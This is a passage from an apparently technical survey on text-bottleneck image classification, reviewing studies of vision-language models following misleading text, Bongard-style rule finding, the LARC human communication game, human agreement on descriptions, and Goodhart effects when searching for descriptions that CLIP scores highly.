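| Reply gives the true number | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| False number, after disabling a few attention heads | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, after disabling them | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

With two to four objects, the models repeated the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four, this rose to 80% or 90%. The models were also less certain of the larger counts initially, even though those counts were correct. The log-odds model predicts this pattern, since the same textual evidence has more effect when the visual evidence is weak. However, the correlation between uncertainty and repeating the false number was moderate in two of the models and only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision.

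The last two rows show that the copying depends largely on a few attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word or image patch to another. Disabling three heads in Qwen2-VL, and ten in each of the other models, largely stopped the copying without harming ordinary counting. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different vision components, and half of their ten most influential heads were the same, so the copying probably originates in the language model rather than the vision components.

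An instruction to describe four waterlilies presupposes that there are four. A classifier would instead prompt the model with a question about whether there are four, which makes it easier for the model to disagree. Disabling the heads also changed scores on POPE, a yes/no benchmark, by at most one point. The failure rates above are therefore probably too pessimistic for yes/no scoring, but they are a good reason to avoid prompts that present the description as fact.

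A model's general knowledge can override the picture even when the question contains no false information. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Birds were slightly harder than mammals, perhaps because their legs are thinner, so part of the failure may come from difficulty detecting the legs. Used as an interpreter, a model like this would presumably reject "a bird with three legs" when shown a picture of one.

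### What has improved

Two studies tested how models respond when a written claim conflicts with a picture. One of them, *Words or Vision* (2025), gave models an image and a text that either agreed or conflicted with it. When the two conflicted, most models followed the text more than half the time. Open models did so more than proprietary ones, even when they were equally good at ordinary questions about images, and Claude Sonnet was the least affected. Qwen2-VL-7B followed wrong text more often (29%) than correct text (13%).

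*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) gave models facts that contradict common knowledge, in either an image or a sentence. When models had to answer from this evidence, they succeeded 73.9% of the time with the sentence and 45.7% with the image, though the comparison favours the sentence because it states the answer outright. When they had to ignore the evidence and answer from general knowledge, they did about equally well with both (69.5% and 68.9%). The models therefore had much more trouble using an image that contradicted common knowledge than ignoring one.

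Text printed in the image can also interfere with a model's answer. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) showed seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" printed over it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in English and in Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. A more detailed picture might have given a different result, but the images a classifier sorts can contain many printed words, as product photos do.

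Training can reduce some of this. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to prefer answers based on the image over answers suggested by the instruction. This reduced the targeted hallucinations, and performance on other visual tests held steady or improved.

The clearest progress since CLIP is in handling relations and attributes. The newest commercial models also handle some unusual pictures well. Ogata and colleagues' synthetic creatures combine animal shapes with textures and patterns that don't normally go with them, so knowledge of real animals helps little. Gemini 4 Argon scored 96% when the concept was a shape, 93% for textures and 82% for patterns. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94%, 91% and 81%. The best score for patterns among the open-weight models was 59%, where guessing gives 50%. But these tasks don't include false claims about the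 picture, so they don't test whether the newest models still accept them. The counting study does include false claims, but it used models with about seven billion parameters, and its rates may be much too high for today's largest systems.

### Stating a rule and then applying it

The models discussed so far were given a description, but in a few-shot classifier one model may have to both find the description and apply it. Bongard problems test both abilities. Each has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state a rule that separates them, such as triangles on one side and quadrilaterals on the other.

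Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave the 100 original Bongard problems to eight models. In one task, the models had to state the rule. In another, they received the correct pair of concepts and had to say which one applied to each of the twelve drawings. They solved a problem in this task only if all twelve labels were right. For most results, a model had to succeed in two of three attempts, but o1 had only one attempt at labelling.

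| Model | Stated the correct rule | Stated it and labelled all 12 drawings correctly | Labelled all 12 correctly without having stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 11 | 19 |

In 28 of the 44 problems for which it had found the rule, o1 mislabelled at least one of the twelve drawings. Labelling all twelve correctly is a strict standard, since an interpreter that labels each drawing correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it in only 37% of problems, about the same as o1's 16 out of 44.

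But o1 did much worse on some problems than on others. On three problems, it stated the correct rule in all three attempts and then labelled only six of the twelve drawings correctly, no better than guessing. Wüst and colleagues suggest that models may infer the most likely rule from the drawings as a whole, without checking it against each one. A model that works this way can produce a correct description that it is unable to apply.

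The opposite also happened in one problem, where the models failed as describers but succeeded as interpreters. The shapes are on the right side of the drawing in one group and on the left in the other. None of the eight models stated this rule, although 18 of 20 people did. When the models were given the two concepts, seven of them labelled every drawing correctly and the eighth was right 94% of the time.

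Another problem is to decide whether a spiral turns clockwise or counterclockwise. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL both answered "clockwise" for all twelve drawings in every attempt, so both scored 50%. If the test had contained only clockwise spirals, they would have scored 100%, and no one could have told that their answers didn't depend on the drawings.

Newer models did better at finding rules. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 44 rules and GPT-4o found 24, while the average person finds 47, not counting the first problem. Given the true rule and five labelled drawings from each side, Claude labelled the remaining two drawings correctly 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 77.5%. Swapping the positive and negative sides made almost no difference, which suggests that the models weren't simply recalling stored answers to these famous puzzles. But they also saw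 labelled drawings, so they could have ignored the rule and classified by resemblance. According to the paper, a stated rule may not govern a model's predictions.

Neither study measured how often a wrong rule leads to correct labels, because both supplied the correct rule for the labelling task. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) gives figures for a different kind of system, an image classifier that comes with written rules, each mentioning eight visual concepts. One network labelled 97.7% of images correctly, but the system selected the right rule for only 75.0%, so at least 22.7% of the images had a correct label and a wrong explanation. Another network labelled 94.7% correctly, and the system selected the right rule for 54.0%, so the share was at least 40.7%.

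A harder test is to have the model produce something new from its rule. *RuleForge* (2026) introduces 108,797 Bongard-style problems in which models have to recognise or explain a rule and also write a program that draws a new scene obeying it. A model that labels by resemblance would struggle to do this, and a person can see at once whether the scene fits the stated rule.

*Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023) moved from drawings of shapes such as spirals towards photographs, illustrating 1,010 concepts with pictures from the web. Some of its labels are wrong. When Wüst and colleagues used it to test their vision-language programs, they found that the positive examples for "wooden floor living room" included a dining area and a staircase. An interpreter that takes "living room" literally would reject both pictures and lose accuracy, while one that checks only for a wooden floor would accept them and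 gain accuracy.

### Reading more into the text than it says

A capable model can also use a description to infer what the object is, then look for that object instead of the described features. Given "a small red fruit with its seeds on the outside", for example, it may look for strawberries. For ordinary red strawberries, this gives the same result as applying the words literally. But some strawberries are white when ripe, and the model would accept them, whereas a person applying the words literally would not.

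Unlike in description-driven hallucination, the picture does determine the answer here, but the model compares it with a standard the description doesn't state. Subtracting the text's share of the log-odds wouldn't help, because the knowledge the model adds affects how it judges the picture.

Accuracy then measures the description and the model's knowledge together. "The fruit that spectators eat with cream at Wimbledon" has almost no visual content, but a model could use it to sort photographs of fruit perfectly. A precise description would give no higher accuracy, so accuracy no longer shows which description is better. Removing the class name, as Baron and colleagues did for CLIP, doesn't solve this, because a model with enough knowledge can work out the name.

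Filling in also makes the classifier harder to correct. If someone changes "red" to "white" in the strawberry description, the labels may stay the same, because the model uses the text only to identify the concept and relies on what it learned about strawberries in training.

In other applications, filling in is useful. *DEPICT* (2026), a method for judging generated pictures, still uses Lin and colleagues' yes/no question for part of its score. For another part, a model answers questions about the picture and then, without seeing the picture, answers the same questions about what a correct one should show. The prompt for the second step tells the model to go beyond what the text literally states. This makes sense when the text is as short as "a kitchen", which leaves out most of what a kitchen should contain.

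The same technique could reveal what an interpreter adds to a description. One could ask the model, without a picture, about details that the text leaves open, such as whether the small red fruit has green leaves at the top. A confident yes must come from the model, since the text doesn't mention leaves. One could also change a detail to something false and count how many labels change. If "a small blue fruit with its seeds on the outside" still picks out the red strawberries, the colour word doesn't affect those labels.

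Researchers can also test models on concepts they are unlikely to know. Ogata and colleagues collected photographs of 297 species, nearly all of them animals, from articles published since 2025. Their models had to recognise each species from one photograph and three counterexamples. The models still had difficulty telling a new species from its close relatives, and instructions to reason step by step helped little. This may be partly because the models lacked knowledge of the new species, but close relatives also look more alike, so the result can't show how much models normally depend on what they remember.

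People also fill in gaps. Someone who reads "a birthday party" will expect a cake and candles, and might hesitate over a picture of adults standing around in an office. A completely literal interpreter would therefore disagree with people too. Accuracy can't show whether the model adds the same things to a description as human readers do, which is what matters. Testing that requires people who have seen only the description to label the same pictures.

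## People as readers: the LARC communication game and two image-sorting studies

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test with grid puzzles instead of photographs. Each puzzle, taken from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, such as filling every enclosed hole with yellow. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

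In the experiment, one person saw the examples and wrote instructions. Another person, the builder, saw only the instructions and a new grid, and had to draw the result. This is a text bottleneck in which the builder acts as the interpreter and returns a grid instead of a label.

The describers wrote what the builder should expect to see, the size of the output, and what to do, in that order. They then had to solve the puzzle themselves, and the researchers discarded the text if they failed. Describers passed this check about 75% of the time, while builders produced the right grid about 50% of the time. Because the describers had seen the examples, passing shows that they understood the puzzle, but only a builder's attempt shows whether the text conveys it.

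The final data came from 323 people recruited online, who received $6 plus 25 cents for each successful communication. For 354 of the 400 puzzles, at least one description led a builder to the right answer. Acquaviva and colleagues call the collection LARC, for Language-complete ARC.

### Finding one description that works

Collecting 20 annotations for every puzzle would have cost at least $10,800. Acquaviva and colleagues spent $3,667 by treating the search for good descriptions as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each possible description of a puzzle is like a slot machine, and each attempt to build from it is like a pull that either succeeds or fails. The aim is to find one good description for every puzzle with a limited number of attempts.

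The program that assigned work first picked the puzzle with the most uncertain results, measured by the successes and failures of its better descriptions. It then had to choose between collecting a new description and testing an old one. If the puzzle had K descriptions and M attempts so far, the program asked for a new description when

$$K\le M^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\tilde p$$

where p̃ is the success rate of the best description to date. Suppose a puzzle has three descriptions and 16 attempts. If the best description succeeds 75% of the time, M^β is 2, so the program tests an existing description again. If the best one succeeds only 25% of the time, M^β is 8, so the program asks for a fourth. When it tested existing descriptions, it favoured those that had succeeded often or had few attempts.

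This is an efficient way to find good descriptions, but it makes the builders' 50% success rate harder to interpret, because the program gave some puzzles and descriptions more attempts than others. A random description given to a random builder might succeed more or less than 50% of the time.

### What "language-complete" means

Instructions are language-complete if at least one other person can use them to produce the right output without seeing the examples. If a description works for only 30% of builders and five try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. So the finding that 88% of the puzzles had a successful description is consistent with builders failing half the time. The 88% shows that words can convey most of these puzzles to somebody, which is a much weaker claim than that two readers usually understand a description the same way.

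The 50% also comes from a strict criterion, since every square must be right. On a ten-by-ten grid, a builder who gets each square right 99.3% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole grid right only half the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because someone who misreads "hole" will get many squares wrong at once. Still, the cause of a failed grid can be anything from a single slip to a complete misunderstanding.

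The instructions are complete only if the builder already knows a lot. Together, the successful descriptions use 642 different words, none of which are defined for the builder. A describer can write that one shape should "bump into" another and rely on the builder to know when to stop moving the first shape.

### What people write besides instructions

Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions by function. Many resemble computer code, with loops such as "keep going until" and conditions such as "if they do not match". But phrases that tell the builder to do something were only about as common as framing phrases, which introduce the objects that matter, and validation phrases, which give the builder a way to check the result.

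| Device | Example from LARC | Its use to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "1 or 2 squares filled in with the same color on a black background" | shows which objects the instructions concern |
| Validation | "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other" | exposes a wrong reading after the fact |
| Clarification | "once in each 'quadrant'" | rules out other readings of the step before it |
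| Metaphor | "A pattern like a long A" | draws on a shape the reader already knows |

The describers seem to have expected their instructions to be ambiguous and added these phrases to compensate. So people can understand each other without defining every word the same way. A builder who misreads "extend the blue boxes" can notice that the boxes don't touch and try another reading.

To see whether a machine could use the same texts, Acquaviva and colleagues wrote a programming language with 103 operations for the puzzles. A neural network read the instructions and estimated which operations were likely to appear in the program. A search then ran through candidate programs in order of probability for 720 seconds. When the system also had the puzzle's examples, it discarded every program that failed on them:

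$$P(\text{program}\mid w,\text{examples})\;\propto\;P_{\text{gen}}(\text{program}\mid w)\;\mathbf{1}[\text{program fits the examples}]$$

The system could submit three programs for each of 183 test puzzles. Some versions also trained on artificial pairs of programs and English, which the researchers made by attaching a short comment to each operation.

| What the system received | Puzzles solved, ordinary training | Puzzles solved, with artificial pairs |
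|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1 | 0 |
| Examples only | 18 | n/a |
| Both | 16 | 22 |

Language helped only with the artificial pairs, and even then the researchers called the results "comically bad". The comparison favours people because every test puzzle had instructions that had worked for a person, but this advantage is too small to explain a score of one out of 183.

The system scores low with instructions alone partly because it can't check its guesses. When it has examples, it can test thousands of programs against them and reject the wrong ones, but with only text it has to submit its most probable guesses untested. The instructions often include something to check, such as "all blue boxes touching each other", but the system can't run this as a test. It treats the whole text as a paraphrase of the program, so the phrase can only raise the probability it assigns to operations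 that involve blue or touching.

Vocabulary was the other problem. The researchers kept adding operations but still couldn't guarantee that the language covered every puzzle, and each addition made the search larger. There are about 11.6 billion possible programs of five operations chosen from 103. Framing phrases help a person pick out the relevant operations beforehand, and if there are ten of those, only 100,000 programs remain.

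### CLIP and GPT-4 on the same instructions

Acquaviva and colleagues also tested CLIP as a reader, on a simpler task. Given a grid, CLIP had to choose between the grid's own description and one from another puzzle. It was right in 64% of 1,000 trials, where guessing scores 50%. When they replaced every colour word with "COLOR", accuracy fell to 56%, so much of CLIP's small advantage over guessing came from checking whether the grid contained the colours in the text.

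Many LARC descriptions are also too long for CLIP, whose text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words). *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that the descriptions exceed this limit for over 60% of the puzzles. Using the truncated texts to help train a puzzle-solving network lowered its score by 2.0 percentage points. The describers put the instruction for what to do at the end, so truncation may often have removed it. After a language model shortened the texts to an average of 36 tokens, the network scored 50.62%, slightly above the 49.75% it reached without language.

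GPT-4 did better than the program search. It received each grid as text, along with the instructions, the examples or both, and wrote the answer directly. Across all three conditions it solved 109 of the 354 puzzles. One set of instructions involved "drilling a hole", and GPT-4 solved that puzzle only when it also had the examples. The phrase is ambiguous on a flat grid, but at least one builder had understood it from the text alone. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the total is weak evidence of what current models can do with these instructions.

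### Six adjectives and a melanoma

LARC's describers wrote for other people and earned money when they succeeded. In Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, the words came from a classifier. The researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. They then approximated its vector of weights, c, with CLIP's text vectors for 14 general adjectives, such as "round", "dark" and "coarse":

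$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_{14}}\Big\lVert\, c-\sum_{k=1}^{14}a_k v_k\Big\rVert^{2}$$

Here v_k is the vector of the k-th adjective, and a positive a_k links that adjective to malignancy. The adjectives with the highest weights were "low contrast" and "coarse" for malignant lesions, and "smooth" and "round" for benign ones. The researchers did the same for masses in breast X-rays, where "asymmetric" and "large" were linked to malignancy.

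Twelve people without medical training then classified 50 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. They classified the same 50 again with the top three adjectives for each class added to the instructions. They received no other training and no feedback.

| Task | Readers | Accuracy without words | Accuracy with words | Classifier on its test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 12 | 52.2% | 62.0% | 76.5% |
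| Breast masses | 11 | 48.4% | 52.4% | 64.4% |

The rise on melanoma has a p-value of 0.02 in a one-sided test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 19.1 points. Nine of the twelve readers improved. If each reader were equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more would improve about 7% of the time. On breast masses, the readers performed at chance both times. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard and that the images, which were scans of old film, were too poor.

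The session with the words always came second, so practice could explain some of the gain. But accuracy hardly changed between the first and second half of either session, so practice probably doesn't explain all of it. A more serious problem is that nobody received control words. Being told there is a pattern to look for may make people more careful, whatever the words are. The test that Roth and colleagues applied to CLIP would work here too. One group could get random adjectives, and another the real lists with the labels swapped. If readers use the words, people told that smooth, round lesions are malignant should score below 50%.

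Even a well-controlled gain wouldn't show that the words describe the classifier. The cosine similarity between c and its reconstruction from the adjectives was only 0.10 for melanoma and 0.11 for breast masses, so the adjectives capture about 1% of c's squared length (the square of the cosine). By this measure, they fit the classifier no better than 14 directions chosen at random, which would capture 2% to 3% of an arbitrary vector's squared length on average (14/768 or 14/512, since CLIP's vectors have 768 or 512 dimensions, depending on the version).

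The readers could still have benefited, because coarse, irregular lesions really are more suspicious. The researchers scored the readers against the diagnosis, so the study measures their accuracy rather than their agreement with the classifier. Comparing each reader's labels with the classifier's on the same 50 photographs, before and after the reader saw the words, would show whether the words increased that agreement.

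Some of the words also seem to mean different things to CLIP and to people. "Asymmetric" had a moderately benign weight for skin lesions, although doctors treat asymmetry as a warning sign. The meaning of "low contrast" was unclear until the researchers looked at the photographs that best matched it. These suggested a blurred border between the lesion and the surrounding skin. A reader who saw only the words might have looked for a lesion with little variation in colour.

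### Sorting pictures by a caption

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested whether descriptions can convey categories that a neural network has learned without labels. They took two such networks, SeLa and MoCo, both trained on ImageNet photographs, and used each to divide the photographs into 3,000 clusters. Some clusters match an ordinary category, while the photographs in others share a texture, a setting or blurriness.

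A participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one from the cluster, using either a short description or ten example pictures. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A person wrote one set of descriptions, and a program produced the other. The program captioned every photograph in a cluster, then kept the caption most similar to the cluster's other captions and least similar to those from other clusters.

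The table groups the clusters by purity, which is 1 when all the photographs in a cluster have the same ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed.

| Clusters | Purity | Ten example pictures | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa | 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
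| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo | 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

For all but the least pure clusters, a short phrase worked nearly as well as ten pictures, and sometimes it worked better. "Low quality photo", for example, names something a person might not notice in ten pictures of different things. Clusters didn't have to match an ImageNet category. One consisted of babies, although its most common ImageNet label was "bassinet".

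In this study the network determines which photograph is correct, so the scores come closer to measuring agreement with a machine than the melanoma results do. But the wrong photograph was chosen at random from outside the cluster, which makes most questions easy. Laina and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they chose the wrong photograph from the most similar cluster, and people with ten example pictures scored only 55% to 75%. They didn't repeat this test with descriptions.

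The automatic descriptions would probably have done badly on it, because many clusters shared the same one. SeLa's 3,000 clusters had only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters were all captioned "biological species perched on a branch", so a reader could not tell those 27 apart from the text. The program also missed what the images in some clusters had in common. For example, it described a cluster that people might call "felt material" as "tennis ball".

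Another of their tests gives an idea of how much detail the descriptions lose. They searched the web with each automatic description and gave the images they found to SeLa. In 91% of comparisons, SeLa rated these images as a better match for the described cluster than images found for other clusters, but it assigned only 8% of them to exactly that cluster. Descriptions can therefore score above 90% in a choice between two pictures and still leave out most of what separates one cluster from its neighbours.

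### How much people differ over ordinary words

In all these studies, people sometimes failed to apply a description as its source intended. The describer may have written badly, or the describer and the reader may have understood a word differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured such differences in understanding for ten animals and ten American politicians. They asked 1,799 people questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each participant answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, and answered each question twice.

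People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so few were guessing. Between people, the researchers report an average reliability of 50% and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The reported reliability for individual words goes down to 33%, so it must be a stricter measure than simple agreement, and an average of 50% doesn't mean that people's answers were unrelated.

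Their main analysis is better evidence. It sorts people into groups with similar answers, allows for the inconsistency they showed on repeated questions, and is weighted toward fewer groups where the data permit. It found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The estimated chance that two randomly chosen people share a version was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

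People were mostly unaware of this. On average, they expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer, even when hardly anyone else did. Someone who writes or checks descriptions for a classifier may likewise overestimate how many readers would apply them the same way.

These questions are about similarity, however, and a text-bottleneck classifier only needs people to agree on which pictures show a finch. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still identify the same bird as a finch. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on the underlying concept. The number of versions therefore probably exaggerates the problem for labelling pictures.

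Marti and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a test of descriptions. Another 1,000 people answered yes/no questions about whether certain adjectives applied to an animal or politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but people were divided over whether they are graceful. We should therefore not judge a model's reading of "a slippery animal" and "a graceful animal" by the same standard. A model that disagrees with a third of people about "graceful" may be doing as well as anyone could, but the same result for "feathered" would be a serious error.

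Disagreement can also come from the picture. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, had people adjust the features of cartoon faces to make them look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. A new group of 684 people then rated the faces' emotions. The raters disagreed more about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous, but their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the faces made to look happy than for the ambiguous ones.

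Some of this disagreement would disappear in a classifier, because a person who rates a smiling face 0.5 for happiness and another who rates it 0.9 would both probably answer yes to "a happy face". Asking the same person twice helps separate the two causes. Someone who finds a picture ambiguous will tend to change their answer, while someone with a different idea of "happy" will tend to repeat it.

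### Computing the yardstick

The baseline for an interpreter is how often people agree with each other on the same descriptions and images. Suppose m people label an image for a description and y of them say yes. The share of pairs that agree on this image is

$$\frac{y(y-1)+(m-y)(m-y-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

If four of five people say yes, this is 12/20, or 60%. Averaging over all the images gives the agreement between people. The interpreter's agreement with people is the share of people who gave the same label as it did, also averaged over all the images. If the interpreter says yes on this image, that share is 80%.

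Comparing the interpreter with the majority label instead would make it look better than it is, because a majority is more consistent than any one person. On the same image, the interpreter would score 100% against the majority, while two people agree only 60% of the time.

Even a fair comparison can mislead. Suppose many people label 100 images as striped or not striped. Everyone agrees on 60 of them, and 70% say yes on the other 40, which are borderline cases such as a shirt with a single faint band. One interpreter follows the majority on every image. A second does the same but mislabels five of the 60 clear images.

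| | 60 clear images | 40 borderline images | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 100% | 58% | 83.2% |
| Interpreter that follows the majority | 100% | 70% | 88.0% |
| The same, with five clear images wrong | 91.7% | 70% | 83.0% |

The first interpreter agrees with people more than they agree with each other, because it always gives the more popular answer. The second agrees with people almost exactly as much as they agree with each other on average. It makes five mistakes that no person would make, but its high agreement on borderline images offsets them. Researchers should therefore report agreement on the clear images separately.

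Cohen's kappa corrects for chance when there are two readers. Laina and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{obs}}}{D_{\text{exp}}}$$

D_obs is the share of pairs of labels for the same image that differ, and D_exp is the share expected to differ among pairs drawn at random from all the labels. In the example, D_obs is 16.8%. If half of the clear images are striped, 58% of all labels are yes, so D_exp is 48.7% and alpha is 0.66. In Laina and colleagues' test with human descriptions, alpha was 0.64 for SeLa's least pure clusters and 0.98 for the purest.

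The result also depends on which people read the description. The twelve untrained readers of skin photographs know "asymmetric" as an ordinary word, but dermatologists learn to apply it as a diagnostic sign. If the description is meant for dermatologists, the relevant measure is how much they agree with each other.

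## Searching for the descriptions that a fixed model scores highest

LARC's describers wrote for people. A program can instead generate thousands of descriptions, have a fixed model such as CLIP score each one on the example pictures, and keep the one with the highest score. Because the scores contain errors, this search favors both descriptions that fit the concept and descriptions that the model scores too highly. The second tendency is Goodhart pressure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

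Suppose the score of a description is

$$U=V+X$$

where V is how well the description fits when a person reads it and X is the model's error. Let V and X be independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 candidates will then score about 4.6, with V and X contributing about 2.3 each. The winner is a good description, but the best-fitting candidate would have had a V of about 3.2. If the errors vary three times as much as the fit, the winner scores about 10, and only about 1 of that comes from V.

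*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses the same sum for language models trained on a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A model can get a very high reward with almost no improvement in V if extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve, but training can still raise V a great deal if they are rare and independent of V. CLIP's similarity can't exceed 1, so the first case doesn't strictly apply. But since a wrong descriptor barely lowers CLIP's score, even small errors can outweigh differences in fit.

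Testing on new pictures will reveal errors that are due to luck. But some errors are systematic, such as CLIP's match between "a large, stocky cat" and stock photos of jaguars. A description that relies on a systematic error keeps working on new pictures from the same source, so high test accuracy doesn't rule out such an error.

### Perfect scores by luck

A few-shot task might have eight pictures, four that show the concept and four that don't. If a description is meaningless, in the sense that the interpreter's answers amount to coin flips, the interpreter gets all eight labels right with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. Among 1,000 independent candidates of this kind, about four will fit perfectly on average, and the chance that at least one does is 98%.

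If one candidate is the true description and the other 999 are meaningless, the program has to choose among several candidates with perfect scores. The last column below shows how often a random choice among them picks the true description.

| Labelled pictures | Chance that a meaningless description fits | Expected lucky fits among 999 | Chance of choosing the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 62 | 2% |
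| 8 | 1/256 | 3.9 | 25% |
| 12 | 1/4,096 | 0.24 | 89% |
| 16 | 1/65,536 | 0.015 | 99% |

Each additional picture halves the number of descriptions that fit by chance, so a search through a million candidates instead of a thousand needs only about ten more pictures to keep that number the same.

Real candidates are rarely independent, and a thousand paraphrases of one bad idea are less likely to include a description that fits every picture by chance than a thousand independent candidates are. But as pictures are added, a nearly right description is much more likely than a nonsensical one to keep fitting them all. A description that gives the right label 80% of the time fits eight pictures with probability 17% and sixteen with probability 3%. If the search produces 50 such descriptions, about eight will fit all eight pictures, and one or two will fit all sixteen.

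### Favouring plain language

Preferring ordinary language reduces the number of serious candidates. If only 50 of the 1,000 meaningless candidates are phrases that a person might write, limiting the search to those 50 cuts the expected number of lucky fits to eight pictures from about four to 0.2. A gentler version penalises each description according to how improbable it is under a language model. Each correct label doubles the evidence for a description over coin flipping, so a string that is 1,000 times less probable than "a red mug" needs about ten more correct labels to be equally credible.

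Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used this idea to bound the error of a searched prompt on new pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(w)\le r(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(w)}+\log\frac{n}{\delta}+2}{2n-1}}$$

Here R(w) is the error rate on new pictures, r(w) is the error rate on the n training pictures, and P(w) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. With several classes, w stands for all their prompts. The bound is tighter for more probable text and for larger n. It assumes that CLIP's training didn't include the pictures used in the search, which is hard to check because CLIP's training data are not public.

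Their search builds prompts one token at a time, always adding the token that leaves the fewest training errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such classifier made 2.3% errors on its training pictures and 2.8% on new ones. With only 20 training pictures per class, the figures were 2.0% and 13.8%. For this smaller training set, the upper bound on the error for new pictures was 63.4% with the language model's probabilities as the prior. When every string counted as equally likely, the bound was 167.5%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also warns that such bounds can become vacuous when examples are few and the prior is uninformative.

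Akinwande and colleagues also flipped some training labels at random. Accuracy on the training pictures fell along with accuracy on new ones, so the search could not memorise the wrong labels. However, a prompt that generalises well can still be gibberish. Adding the plain-language penalty to the search improved the bound but made the prompts barely more coherent.

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) found that, without such a penalty, captioning systems trained on CLIP-based scores soon produced repeated words and broken grammar. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) had reported the same problem and added a grammar score to the reward, using a small network trained to tell real captions from copies with words repeated, removed or shuffled. This discourages garbled text, but not grammatical phrases such as "Click to enlarge photo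 of a Chihuahua".

### Extract and Explore

That kind of phrase turned up repeatedly in *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024), which trained a language model to write descriptions that CLIP and similar models score highly. The paper uses this method, called Extract and Explore, to learn which features of a text raise its score.

The language model, Mistral-7B, answers 25 questions about each class, which range from "Describe a photo of a…" to requests for a poem. Each answer d earns a reward based on its average similarity to as many as 256 pictures of the class:

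$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\tau\cos\big(u(x),v(d)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

D is the set of pictures, u and v are the picture and text vectors, and τ is a constant. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model's word probabilities have moved from their original values. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high reward more likely, while the KL term keeps the text close to ordinary language. The program adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

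After training, the language model writes 25 descriptions for each class, which are used together as that class's texts. Most contain the class name, so the classifier isn't a true text bottleneck. The reward also doesn't depend on any other class. A phrase that raises any text's similarity to any photograph can therefore earn a high reward, even if it doesn't help distinguish one flower from another.

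Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested seven models on six datasets. Accuracy was higher than with CLIP's 80 handwritten templates in 33 of the 42 combinations. Most of the other nine involved the cars dataset or DFN, a model that already scored between 79% and 96% with the templates.

They then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions. A description counted as informative if it gave any detail about the class beyond its name. The table shows the results for CLIP and SigLIP.

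| Dataset | CLIP: templates | CLIP: trained text | Informative | SigLIP: templates | SigLIP: trained text | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 63.31% | 73.65% | 55% | 82.48% | 86.81% | 45% |
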